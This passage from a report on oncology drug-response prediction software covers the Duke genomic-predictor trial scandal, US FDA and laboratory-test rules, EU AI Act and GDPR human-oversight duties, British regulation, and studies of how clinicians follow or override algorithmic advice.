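|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin, docetaxel | 270 | 56 | November 2010 |
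| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 80 | 47 | November 2010 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 117 | 24 | February 2011 |

The evidence behind the lung-cancer trials was weak even taken at face value. The team had tested the cisplatin model on ovarian cancer but not on tumours from lung-cancer patients. It had tested the pemetrexed model only on 17 cell lines, and it apparently never published the vinorelbine model.

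Baggerly and Coombes first wrote to the Duke team in November 2006. The exchange broke down in June 2007, and that November *Nature Medicine* published their criticisms with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who defended the method. The Duke team said nearly all the mistakes were clerical errors that did not affect the models.

Almost two years later, in September 2009, reviewers at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) rejected a proposal for another lung-cancer trial, which would have used six of the Duke models. They also noticed references in it to trials already under way. Baggerly and Coombes published their full analysis at about the same time. Duke suspended its three trials in October and asked two outside statisticians to review the method.

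In November, Baggerly sent Duke a report on newly posted data for cisplatin and pemetrexed, in which every validation sample had the wrong label. University leaders withheld the report from the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers wrote that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results, but still judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed". They also wrote that the pemetrexed model endangered nobody because no trial was using it, although at least one trial was. Duke restarted the trials in February 2010.

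In April, the NCI learned that it was partly funding one of the lung-cancer trials and demanded the data and code. Its staff could not reproduce the cisplatin results. More than 30 statisticians and bioinformaticians wrote to the NCI's director in July, and Duke suspended the trials again. The statistician William Barry then found the original cisplatin measurements, which differed from those the team had given the NCI. With the correct values, the link between prediction and response disappeared. In a set of 133 breast-cancer patients, 12 responders were recorded as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders, so the totals were still correct.

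Duke ended the trials, and the team began to retract its papers. In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that investigates scientific fraud, found that Potti had engaged in research misconduct. Retraction Watch's *It’s official* (2015) reports more than ten retractions and several settled lawsuits.

### Why clinicians and review boards missed the faults

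The treating doctors had little chance of noticing a wrong prediction, because the models chose among standard drugs. If a patient received the worse drug and did not respond, it would have looked like an ordinary failure of chemotherapy. Baggerly and Coombes point out that doctors develop a feel for a single marker, such as one where a high value means a poor outlook, but have to take a 50-gene signature on faith.

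The ethics board understood that the FDA did not regard a computational model as a device. It also reasoned that choosing among standard treatments posed no significant risk. But one standard drug may work better than another for a particular patient, and a model with swapped labels would recommend the worse one.

The scientific review committee apparently trusted the papers because good journals had accepted them. Two journals later refused to print letters from Baggerly and Coombes about other papers on the method. University leaders thought the dispute was an obscure disagreement about statistics.

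Duke's cancer centre had an established system for running trials, but a separate genomics institute oversaw these three. Outcome data did not go into a secure database, so investigators could have seen some results as they came in. A member of the safety monitoring board had worked closely with some of the lead investigators, and some investigators had patents on the models or ties to companies set up to sell them. Duke eventually contacted 162 co-authors of 40 of Potti's papers. About two-thirds of the papers needed full or partial retraction, but no co-author had asked for one before then.

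The Institute of Medicine concluded that the normal checks would have caught or prevented many of the problems. Most of the people involved seem to have assumed that someone else had already checked the model.

### Locking the model before it guides treatment

The Institute of Medicine's main remedy is to lock the model. Researchers write down every step from the raw measurement to the result, including the cut-off between "sensitive" and "resistant", and then stop changing the procedure. They confirm the locked model on new samples, ideally without access to the patients' outcomes. A certified clinical laboratory then develops and validates the test. The test can cross what the Institute calls the "bright line" and guide treatment in a trial only after this validation. If researchers later change the test, they have to validate it again and get the ethics board's approval, and they may have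 to restart the trial.

A simple calculation illustrates why this matters. Suppose a worthless model is right about each patient half the time. In a test on 20 patients, it has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, which would look like 70% accuracy. If the researchers try 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 0.70

Real versions of a model are similar, so the true figure would be lower. The best of many attempts will still look better than it is. The Duke team used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so it had not tested one fixed model on both.

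Locking a model lets other people test exactly what doctors will use. For the same reason, the Institute also wants researchers to release their data and code. Locking does not make a model correct, however. If Duke had locked its pemetrexed model, its predictions would still have been backwards for every patient.

The NCI turned these ideas into 30 criteria for the trials it supports. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* (McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues, 2013) explains them. Several seem to fit the Duke case. Investigators have to search journals and retraction notices for doubts about the model and resolve them. The study statistician has to control a secure database. The model also has to work on one case at a time, so that a patient's result does not depend on who else is in the batch. Other funders can adopt the criteria, but the NCI cannot require them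 to.

### When a trial needs an exemption

An investigational device exemption lets researchers use an unauthorised device on patients in a study. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA has to approve the exemption before the trial starts. For other devices, approval from an ethics board is normally enough. Some diagnostic tests need no exemption, for example if taking the sample is safe and doctors confirm the result with an established method before acting on it.

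For a model that selects treatment, the risk depends mainly on what patients could lose if its result is wrong. A trial in which the model could lead Maria to give up a drug known to work would probably count as significant risk. A trial that recorded the model's prediction but hid it from the oncologist choosing her treatment probably would not, unless the trial required a dangerous extra biopsy.

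Sponsors of cancer-drug trials can ask the FDA to decide the question in their application to test the drug. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Guidance on Next-Generation Sequencing* describes a draft of this procedure, which the agency finalised in 2019. The sponsor explains how the trial will use the test results, how common the marker is and what kind of sample the test needs.

The FDA told the Duke investigators in 2009 that their tests needed to go through the exemption process. They changed their protocols and wrote back to ask whether the exemption was still necessary. The FDA has no record of receiving the letter, and the ethics board took the lack of a reply to mean no exemption was needed. The Institute of Medicine believes an FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the faults, because the agency would have asked for validation data and a locked model.

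### What a companion diagnostic must show

A companion diagnostic is a test that a drug's label requires for the drug's safe and effective use. One example is the BRAF mutation test that doctors use before prescribing vemurafenib. The developer of a companion diagnostic has to show that it measures the marker accurately and reproducibly, and that the result identifies patients for whom the drug is safe and effective. Evidence that it identifies the right patients usually comes from samples from the drug's own trials. The FDA generally aims to approve a new drug and its test together.

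This arrangement suits one test and one drug. It would be hard to apply to a model like Maria's, which ranks many drugs. The developer would need trial evidence for each drug, and each drug's label would have to require the model. The TROP2 test described earlier fits much better because it measures one protein and researchers studied it in a trial of one drug.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

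Developers often want to improve software after its release, which conflicts with locking it. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what standard the new version must meet. It can then make those changes without a new submission.

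Such a plan could in principle let a developer retrain a model on data from new patients. Each version would still be locked, so doctors would use a fixed model until the next one had passed the agreed tests. The plans that the FDA has authorised for cancer software from the company Artera are much narrower.

### ArteraAI Prostate

The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The software analyses scanned biopsy slides from men aged 55 or older whose prostate cancer has not spread and who are candidates for curative treatment or active surveillance. According to the FDA's order, it estimates the ten-year risks of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer, to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions".

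The authorised claim is therefore prognostic. An earlier section described evidence that the ArteraAI Prostate Test can predict who benefits from short-term hormone treatment, but that claim applies to a different version of the test. Artera offers that version through its own laboratory and advertises the prediction in a brochure.

| | Software authorised by the FDA | Test from Artera's laboratory |
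|---|---|---|
| Data analysed | Biopsy slides | Biopsy slides and clinical data |
| Risks of spread and death | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit from short-term hormone treatment | No | Yes |

Artera trained the authorised software on slides from several randomised trials and other studies, which included 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. The main validation study covered 886 patients at three US sites. In the FDA's summary, the ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the high-risk group, 3.3% in the low-risk group and 8.1% overall.

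In the low-risk group, African American patients had a ten-year risk of 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other patients. Their risk was slightly higher than the average for all men in the study. Only 72 African American patients took part, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the FDA says doctors should take this into account.

A pathologist has to confirm that the biopsy contains cancer, choose the slides with the most aggressive-looking tumour, check the image quality, and approve the report before it goes to the doctor. The doctor then considers the result alongside a full standard evaluation. The FDA relied partly on this arrangement when it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, noting that the result was unlikely to be the only factor in a decision. But the pathologist can check only whether the software received a suitable image, and neither the pathologist nor the doctor can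 tell from the slide whether a predicted risk of 3% should have been 9%.

The change plan covers only additional scanners. Artera would have to submit the software to the FDA again if it departed from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it made a major change to the intended use.

Later authorisations have also been prognostic. ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared on 4 May 2026, estimates the risk of distant spread from slides of the removed tumour and the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that the algorithm is locked, and the change plan covers only scanners and file formats. TumorSight Risk, described earlier, is also prognostic. A developer claiming that its software predicts benefit from a drug probably could not rely on similarity to these products,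 because predicting drug benefit would be a different intended use.

### How few authorised tools have been tested on patients

Even a full FDA review does not necessarily show that patients do better when doctors use a test. The Institute of Medicine noted in 2012 that the agency does not require such evidence when it evaluates a clinical test. Artera's 886-patient study, for instance, compared risk groups with each other, not men whose doctors had seen the score with men whose doctors had not.

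In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for only 34 of them. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Three of the 34 concerned treatment, and most of the rest concerned diagnosis or screening.

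The true number of trials may be higher, because the team found registered trials through links in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed any that a summary left out. The team also describes the 34 trials as prospective, although it classes four of them as retrospective in its own breakdown. Neither problem is likely to overturn the main finding, given how large the gap is.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) reported the review in September and stressed that the results do not mean the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. Missing evidence may still be a warning sign. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, of 903 authorised AI devices, those without information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

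The gap matters more for some devices than for others. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices in the review, and a program that outlines an organ on a scan may need little more than proof that it is accurate. A model that chooses a cancer drug needs more evidence, because an accurate prediction can still lead to a worse decision, as in the earlier radiotherapy example.

### The laboratory route

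A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long held that these tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce its rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over four years. Two associations that represent laboratories and molecular pathologists sued.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service rather than a device, and that Congress had placed laboratories under a different law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulation. Congress could still give the FDA authority over these tests, but a bill to do so, the VALID Act, failed in 2022.

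Even after the ruling, a company that sells a drug-response model to hospitals is selling a device under FDA control. The law is less clear when a hospital laboratory writes its own model and reports the output as part of its test. The hospital could argue that the model is part of the laboratory's service, while the FDA could argue that the model is separate software.

Under CLIA, inspectors check a laboratory's staff, quality control and records. A laboratory that develops its own test must establish how accurate and repeatable the measurements are. The laboratory director, usually a doctor or a scientist with a doctorate, is responsible for ensuring that the method gives reliable results. CLIA does not require proof that the result predicts what will happen to a patient, or that using it improves care.

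For Maria's model, a laboratory could show that it measures the activity of her genes correctly and that the software gives 34% every time it receives the same data. The laboratory could meet CLIA's requirements without any evidence that the 34% is well calibrated. A good director would ask for that evidence too, but may not have the statistical training to judge it.

Under the Duke trial protocols, a certified laboratory was to measure gene activity. When the laboratory first assessed the tests, it was only registered, meaning that it had applied for certification and could operate until an inspection. It became certified during the trials. Certification would not have revealed the swapped labels in the data behind the models.

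### Does this leave a gap?

Laboratories argue that there is no gap in oversight, or that FDA review would be the wrong way to fill it. Hospital pathologists know their methods and can discuss a result with the treating doctor. They can also update a test quickly, or offer one for a cancer so rare that no company would pay for an FDA application. New York State already reviews many tests that laboratories run on samples from the state, and Medicare contractors ask for evidence of clinical value before they pay for many molecular tests.

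Supporters of FDA oversight reply that these checks are patchy. A payment decision does not stop a laboratory from offering a test, and one laboratory can now serve patients across the country. The Institute of Medicine warned in 2012 that the laboratory route lets academic centres bring complex tests into clinical use without outside regulatory review, even though they have less experience than companies in overseeing product development.

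The gap seems small for a test that reports a well-known mutation, which an oncologist can look up, and larger for a learned model. For software like Artera's, the FDA requires validation on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Duke's models would have failed such a test if it had been run honestly. FDA review would still not prove that a learned model helps patients.

A test that took the laboratory route can still be well supported. Artera's prediction about hormone treatment, for example, is supported by a randomised trial. A hospital that wants to use a laboratory's predictive test therefore has to examine the trial evidence itself.

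The ruling may also affect future trials. The exemption process applies to devices, so a university in Duke's position could now argue that its trial needs no exemption because its laboratory's test is not a device. If the NCI funded the trial, its reviewers could still insist on a locked model and blinded validation. In a privately funded trial, that decision might be left entirely to the university's own review boards.

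## What European and British rules require of human oversight

The European Union regulates a drug-response model sold for patient care as a medical device, even if its predictions are easy to check and an oncologist reviews every one. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will also require the developer to design the model so that people can oversee it, and the hospital to assign oversight to people able to do it. A model that a hospital writes for its own patients will mostly be exempt from these duties. Britain also regulates drug-response software as a medical device but has no equivalent of the AI Act.

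### From diagnostic to high-risk AI

The EU has one regulation for medical devices and another for in vitro diagnostics. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide to the official advice on software, explains that software analysing data from samples such as blood or tissue comes under the diagnostics regulation. Whether software counts as a device depends almost entirely on the purpose the developer claims for it, not on how it works.

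The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) counts tests that help to predict treatment response as in vitro diagnostics. A model that ranks drugs for Maria using her gene activity or biopsy slides is therefore an in vitro diagnostic, whereas one that used a CT scan, or her age and diagnosis, would be a medical device.

Regulation (EU) 2017/746 sorts diagnostics into four classes, from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. Class C includes human genetic tests, tests for diagnosing or staging cancer, and tests for managing patients with a life-threatening disease. Maria's model would almost certainly belong in class C, as would a companion diagnostic. The European Medicines Agency's *Companion diagnostics ('in vitro diagnostics')* explains that a companion diagnostic must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products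 before sale. It also describes how the notified body obtains a scientific opinion on whether the test suits the drug.

Under Rule 11 of the medical-device regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

The exact class makes little difference under the AI Act, because an AI system that is itself a device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III and diagnostics in classes B, C and D meet this test, according to joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and the MDCG (2025), which represents the member states on medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and diagnostics are high-risk.

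The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so a plain table of mutations and matching drug labels, written entirely by people, probably falls outside it, even if the table is a medical device. Since July 2026, the Act's definition of a safety component has excluded features that serve only convenience or efficiency. A message-sorting tool for oncologists inside a device might be excluded. An agent that could record a missing marker result as negative probably would not be, because its failure could endanger a patient.

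### Tools that a hospital makes for itself

If bioinformaticians at Maria's hospital wrote the model and only that hospital used it, it would not be high-risk under the MDCG's guidance, because no notified body has to assess such in-house devices. The hospital would then have neither the developer's duties under Article 14 of the AI Act nor the user's duties under Article 26. If the hospital bought an identical model, the company that sold it would have the Article 14 duties and the hospital would have the Article 26 duties.

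In-house tools must still meet conditions under Article 5(5) of the diagnostics regulation. The hospital's model must meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must run a quality management system and review its experience of using the model on patients. The hospital may not supply the model to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. From 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

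The argument for lighter rules for in-house tools is that a hospital knows its own patients and can correct a tool quickly. But Duke developed its models in-house, and its staff and boards failed to notice the swapped labels. The MDCG's guidance isn't binding, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could still interpret the exemption more narrowly.

### Article 14 from the oncologist's chair

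*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The Act lists five things the people overseeing a system must be able to do. Suppose Maria's hospital has bought a model that ranks forty drugs, and her oncologist is looking at the result.

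The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. The oncologist would need to know, for example, that few of the patients in the training data had already received immunotherapy. Monitoring is harder for one doctor to do alone. If the laboratory changed its sequencing kit and the model began to rank the same drug first for nearly everyone, an oncologist who sees three such patients a month might not notice, so the hospital would have to look at all the results together.

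Oversight staff must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act particularly mentions systems that give information or recommendations for people's decisions, as a drug ranking does. A developer might add a warning to the login screen, but the oncologist would still see one drug in large type above the other thirty-nine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context would include the 10 to 20 minutes per patient at the Beijing meetings described earlier.

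The third requirement is to interpret the output correctly. Maria's oncologist has to know that 34% is the chance that her tumours will shrink on a scan, not her chance of surviving the year, and has to know how uncertain that figure is. The explanations that many tools offer may not help much. Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, point out that highlighting the influential parts of a slide does not ensure that the model relied on anything biologically meaningful. They favour models that first estimate features doctors recognise, such as tumour grade, and base the recommendation on those. If the model estimates grade 1 and the pathologist has found grade 2, the oncologist can correct the grade and the recommendation changes.

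The oncologist must be free to leave the system unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding a ranking is easy in principle, since the oncologist can simply prescribe docetaxel. Reversing an output may be harder if the software has already sent the trials office a message that Maria is unlikely to respond to a study drug, because someone has to find that message and withdraw it.

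The last requirement is that people can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This makes most sense for machines that act, such as surgical robots. Even then, the MDCG warns against letting staff intervene in critical parts of an operation by a highly autonomous robot if that would put the patient at risk. A hospital could stop a drug ranking by switching off the model and sending out laboratory reports without the ranking. It would also have to make sure that no old ranking in a patient's file still appeared to be current.

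These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it would be hard to prove that a developer had failed to make an oncologist aware of a bias. The MDCG's guidance gives them more force by treating oversight as a risk control, for which device law sets an order: safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and information for users last. A developer who could reduce over-reliance by redesigning the screen should therefore do so rather than only warn users. Under the guidance, developers should also validate human oversight, but it doesn't specify how many wrong predictions clinicians would have to catch.

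### The developer's duties and the hospital's

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority. The deployer is normally the hospital rather than the individual doctor. The table compares the deployer's main duties with those of the company that sells the model.

| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Designs the software so that people can understand, question and stop it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
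| Instructions | Explains the purpose, limits and correct use | Uses the software as instructed |
| Data | Trains and tests on sufficiently representative data | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Monitors the software after sale | Monitors its use, suspends it if it may present a risk, and reports serious incidents |

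Overseers need the "authority" Article 26 requires because a junior doctor who spots that the model received the wrong biopsy result cannot oversee it well if only the head of department can set the ranking aside. The required "support" could reasonably include time for oversight. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so it might assign one pathologist to check inputs and ask the molecular tumour board to judge the predictions.

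Hospitals may also learn little from logs kept for only six months. In the most favourable board trial described earlier, the median time to progression was 5.5 months, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose many of them before it knew how the patients had done. However, six months is only the minimum, and the law requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose.

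### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties for AI in medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Members of the European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

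| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| May 2021 and May 2022 | The current regulations on medical devices and on diagnostics begin to apply, with longer deadlines for many older products |
| 2 February 2025 | Staff training in AI becomes a duty under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace duties under the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
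| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, begin for AI in devices and diagnostics |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use |

Device law already requires developers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account what users know, and to explain the product's performance and limits. The training duty also applies now, including to in-house tools, but the amendment weakened it. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

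Article 14 will not cover some models even well after August 2028. A company that has sold a model in the EU before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to release early and to put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline even if their design hasn't changed, but the Act doesn't define "public authorities", so it is unclear whether the term includes state-run hospitals.

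The Commission may also limit most of the developer's obligations, including Article 14, before they begin, wherever device law gives at least equal protection. Article 26 is not among the obligations it can limit, so the hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the software even if the Commission relaxed the rules on designing it for human oversight.

A larger change could come from COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device regulations. It would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The industry association MedTech Europe supports this in its *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), arguing that two parallel sets of requirements create overlapping work and that one set could maintain the same safety standards. The best reason for caution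 is that, according to the MDCG's guidance, the current device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

The effect on hospitals has had less attention. The proposal would move devices to a list of products to which little of the AI Act applies directly. The 2026 amendment did this for machinery and instructed the Commission to copy the design requirements, including human oversight, into machinery law. The instruction did not cover Article 26. If lawmakers treated devices the same way, developers would still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals might lose their duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to assign competent people to it.

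The proposal was still some way from adoption in mid-2026. The Council of the EU's progress report on it, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), is dated 5 June. According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, the member states welcomed the proposal's aims but needed to do more work before agreeing on a common position.

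### Whether a patient can demand an explanation

The AI Act's right to an explanation would not normally help Maria. *Article 86* gives people adversely affected by certain decisions the right to learn what part an AI system played in them, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. A drug-response model is instead high-risk because it is a medical device. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is also limited to Annex III uses.

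There may be an exception when a public body decides what care to fund. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential services, including health care. If a public insurer refused to pay for Maria's off-label drug because its software predicted too low a response, she could argue that Article 86 applied.

Data-protection law may give a patient further rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that Article 86 applies only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already provide a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. If such a decision uses health or genetic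 data, it generally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 may apply even if an oncologist signs the prescription, following a December 2023 Court of Justice ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the agency would not fully explain how it calculated its scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

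The reasoning could plausibly apply to a drug prediction. A company calculates Maria's 34% from her personal data and sends it to the hospital, whose doctors cannot reconstruct it. The choice of cancer treatment surely affects her as much as a loan would. Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision likewise counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence over it.

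There are also good reasons to doubt this argument. The ruling concerned contracts and relied on evidence that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A tumour board considers other evidence, and Maria can accept or decline what it recommends. The argument is therefore strongest when a low predicted response removes a treatment option, because she cannot accept a drug that nobody offers her.

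A court would also need to know how much the prediction influenced the board. Suppose a board chooses the model's first-ranked drug for 90 of 100 patients. If its members wrote down their own choices beforehand and already agreed with the model in 80 cases, the model changed at most ten decisions and the board rejected its advice in half of the 20 disagreements, which is hardly automatic acceptance. If the members saw the ranking first and recorded nothing, the same 90% could mean that they follow whatever the model recommends.

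If Article 22 did apply, Maria could demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. She could also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that this information must explain, in a way the person can understand, how the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

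### The British position

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Under these rules, developers of most diagnostics can declare that their own product meets the requirements, then register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A model like Maria's could therefore reach a hospital in London with less outside scrutiny than it would need to reach one in Paris. However, many developers will seek EU approval anyway, and the MHRA accepts many products that have it. The agency has been preparing stricter risk classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations.

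No British statute lists abilities like those in Article 14. The health service in England has two software safety standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. Both require a log of possible hazards and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A hospital could log over-reliance on a drug ranking as a hazard, but the standards largely leave the choice of remedy to the hospital.

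The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but this test raises much the same question about a board that always follows the model. The Act loosened the general limits on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for health and genetic data.

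The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. The commission's call for evidence covered how to divide responsibility between developers, health organisations and clinicians, which the AI Act addresses in Articles 14 and 26.

British patients appear to want health professionals to oversee AI. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK online, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. When asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose an assurance that health professionals would remain involved, making it the most popular option. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased decisions about health care. Colliver and colleagues add that a clinician who cannot follow a tool's reasoning can only rubber-stamp or reject its output, so keeping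 a professional involved would not by itself give these patients the supervision they expect.

### A duty in Europe, a way out in America

In US law, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation is one of four criteria for excluding software from device regulation. EU law requires developers to enable oversight of software that is already regulated. The table shows how the two approaches apply to the tools discussed earlier. The EU entries in the first two rows are inferences from the rules.

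| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up approved drugs for a typed EGFR result | Not a device, if it allows independent review | Probably a diagnostic, but perhaps not AI |
| Ranks chemotherapies from the diagnosis and published trials | Not a device, if it allows independent review | Medical device; high-risk if it uses AI |
| Predicts response from gene activity or slides, sold to hospitals | Device function | Diagnostic; high-risk AI |
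| The same model, written and used by one hospital | Unsettled | In-house device; not high-risk |

In the US, giving oncologists the trial reports behind a chemotherapy ranking can spare a developer an FDA review. The EU offers no such exemption, however good the explanation. But the US incentive does not help with a model like Maria's, which is a device function however well the developer explains it. The EU duty will apply to such a model if a company sells it, and oncologists are least able to check the reasoning of this kind of software.

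## How clinicians respond to the software's advice

Lawmakers in the US and Europe rely heavily on clinicians being able to question and override software. That ability protects patients only if clinicians override wrong advice and follow correct advice. In experiments, many follow wrong advice or reject correct advice without good reason. Measures that reduce one mistake can easily increase the other.

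### Radiation doses before and after advice

One of the most detailed studies in oncology concerns radiation, not drugs. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked physicians and residents at two US medical centres to choose the dose for the rest of a patient's radiotherapy, partway through the course. They received advice from ARCliDS, a program that compares measurements from before and during treatment, estimates the chances of controlling the tumour and of causing complications at each dose, and recommends a dose.

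Nine clinicians assessed the same eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians assessed the same nine patients with liver cancer, for a total of 72 evaluations for each disease. For each patient, the clinician studied the scans and treatment plan, entered a dose, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The clinician then saw the recommended dose, the estimated outcomes over a range of doses and the uncertainty in both, and entered a dose again. Clinicians could not change their first answer.

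The clinicians changed 41 of the lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the liver decisions (47%). Most changes were towards the recommended dose, and they tended to be larger when the clinician had started further from it. Individuals differed greatly. Two clinicians never changed a lung dose, while at least one changed all eight. One of those two had given every recommendation the highest trust rating. The other wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. For a liver patient, the same clinician lowered the dose from 7 to 4 grays (units of radiation dose) per session, close to the recommended 4.2. That clinician's refusals in lung cancer therefore seem to have come from knowledge of the trials, not from a general distrust of software.

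Clinicians agreed more with each other after they saw the software's advice. On a scale where 1 means that all clinicians choose the same dose for each patient, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. These levels are still low, and agreement could also rise if the software led clinicians towards the same wrong dose. Confidence tended to be higher for doses near standard care, but this pattern was clear only in liver cancer.

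The study cannot show whether the changes would have helped patients, because each patient received only one dose and the effect of a different dose is unknown. Niraula and colleagues scored the changes using ARCliDS's own estimates, multiplying the chance of controlling the tumour by the chance of avoiding complications. On this scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was about 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. Even these tiny gains are partly circular, because the estimates came from the same program that gave the advice.

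The patients came from the data used to train the program, so its advice may be worse for new patients. No group of clinicians reconsidered their doses without advice, so some of the changes may have come from the second look alone. The researchers found no sign of over-reliance, but they did not deliberately include wrong advice, which would have been the best way to test for it.

### Following wrong advice

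In an early experiment, Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for written cases of depression, with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning tool. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with a panel of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, simple explanation, agreement fell significantly.

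In the recent experiment closest to drug-response prediction, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) showed physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups, so the labels had no predictive value. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

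| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
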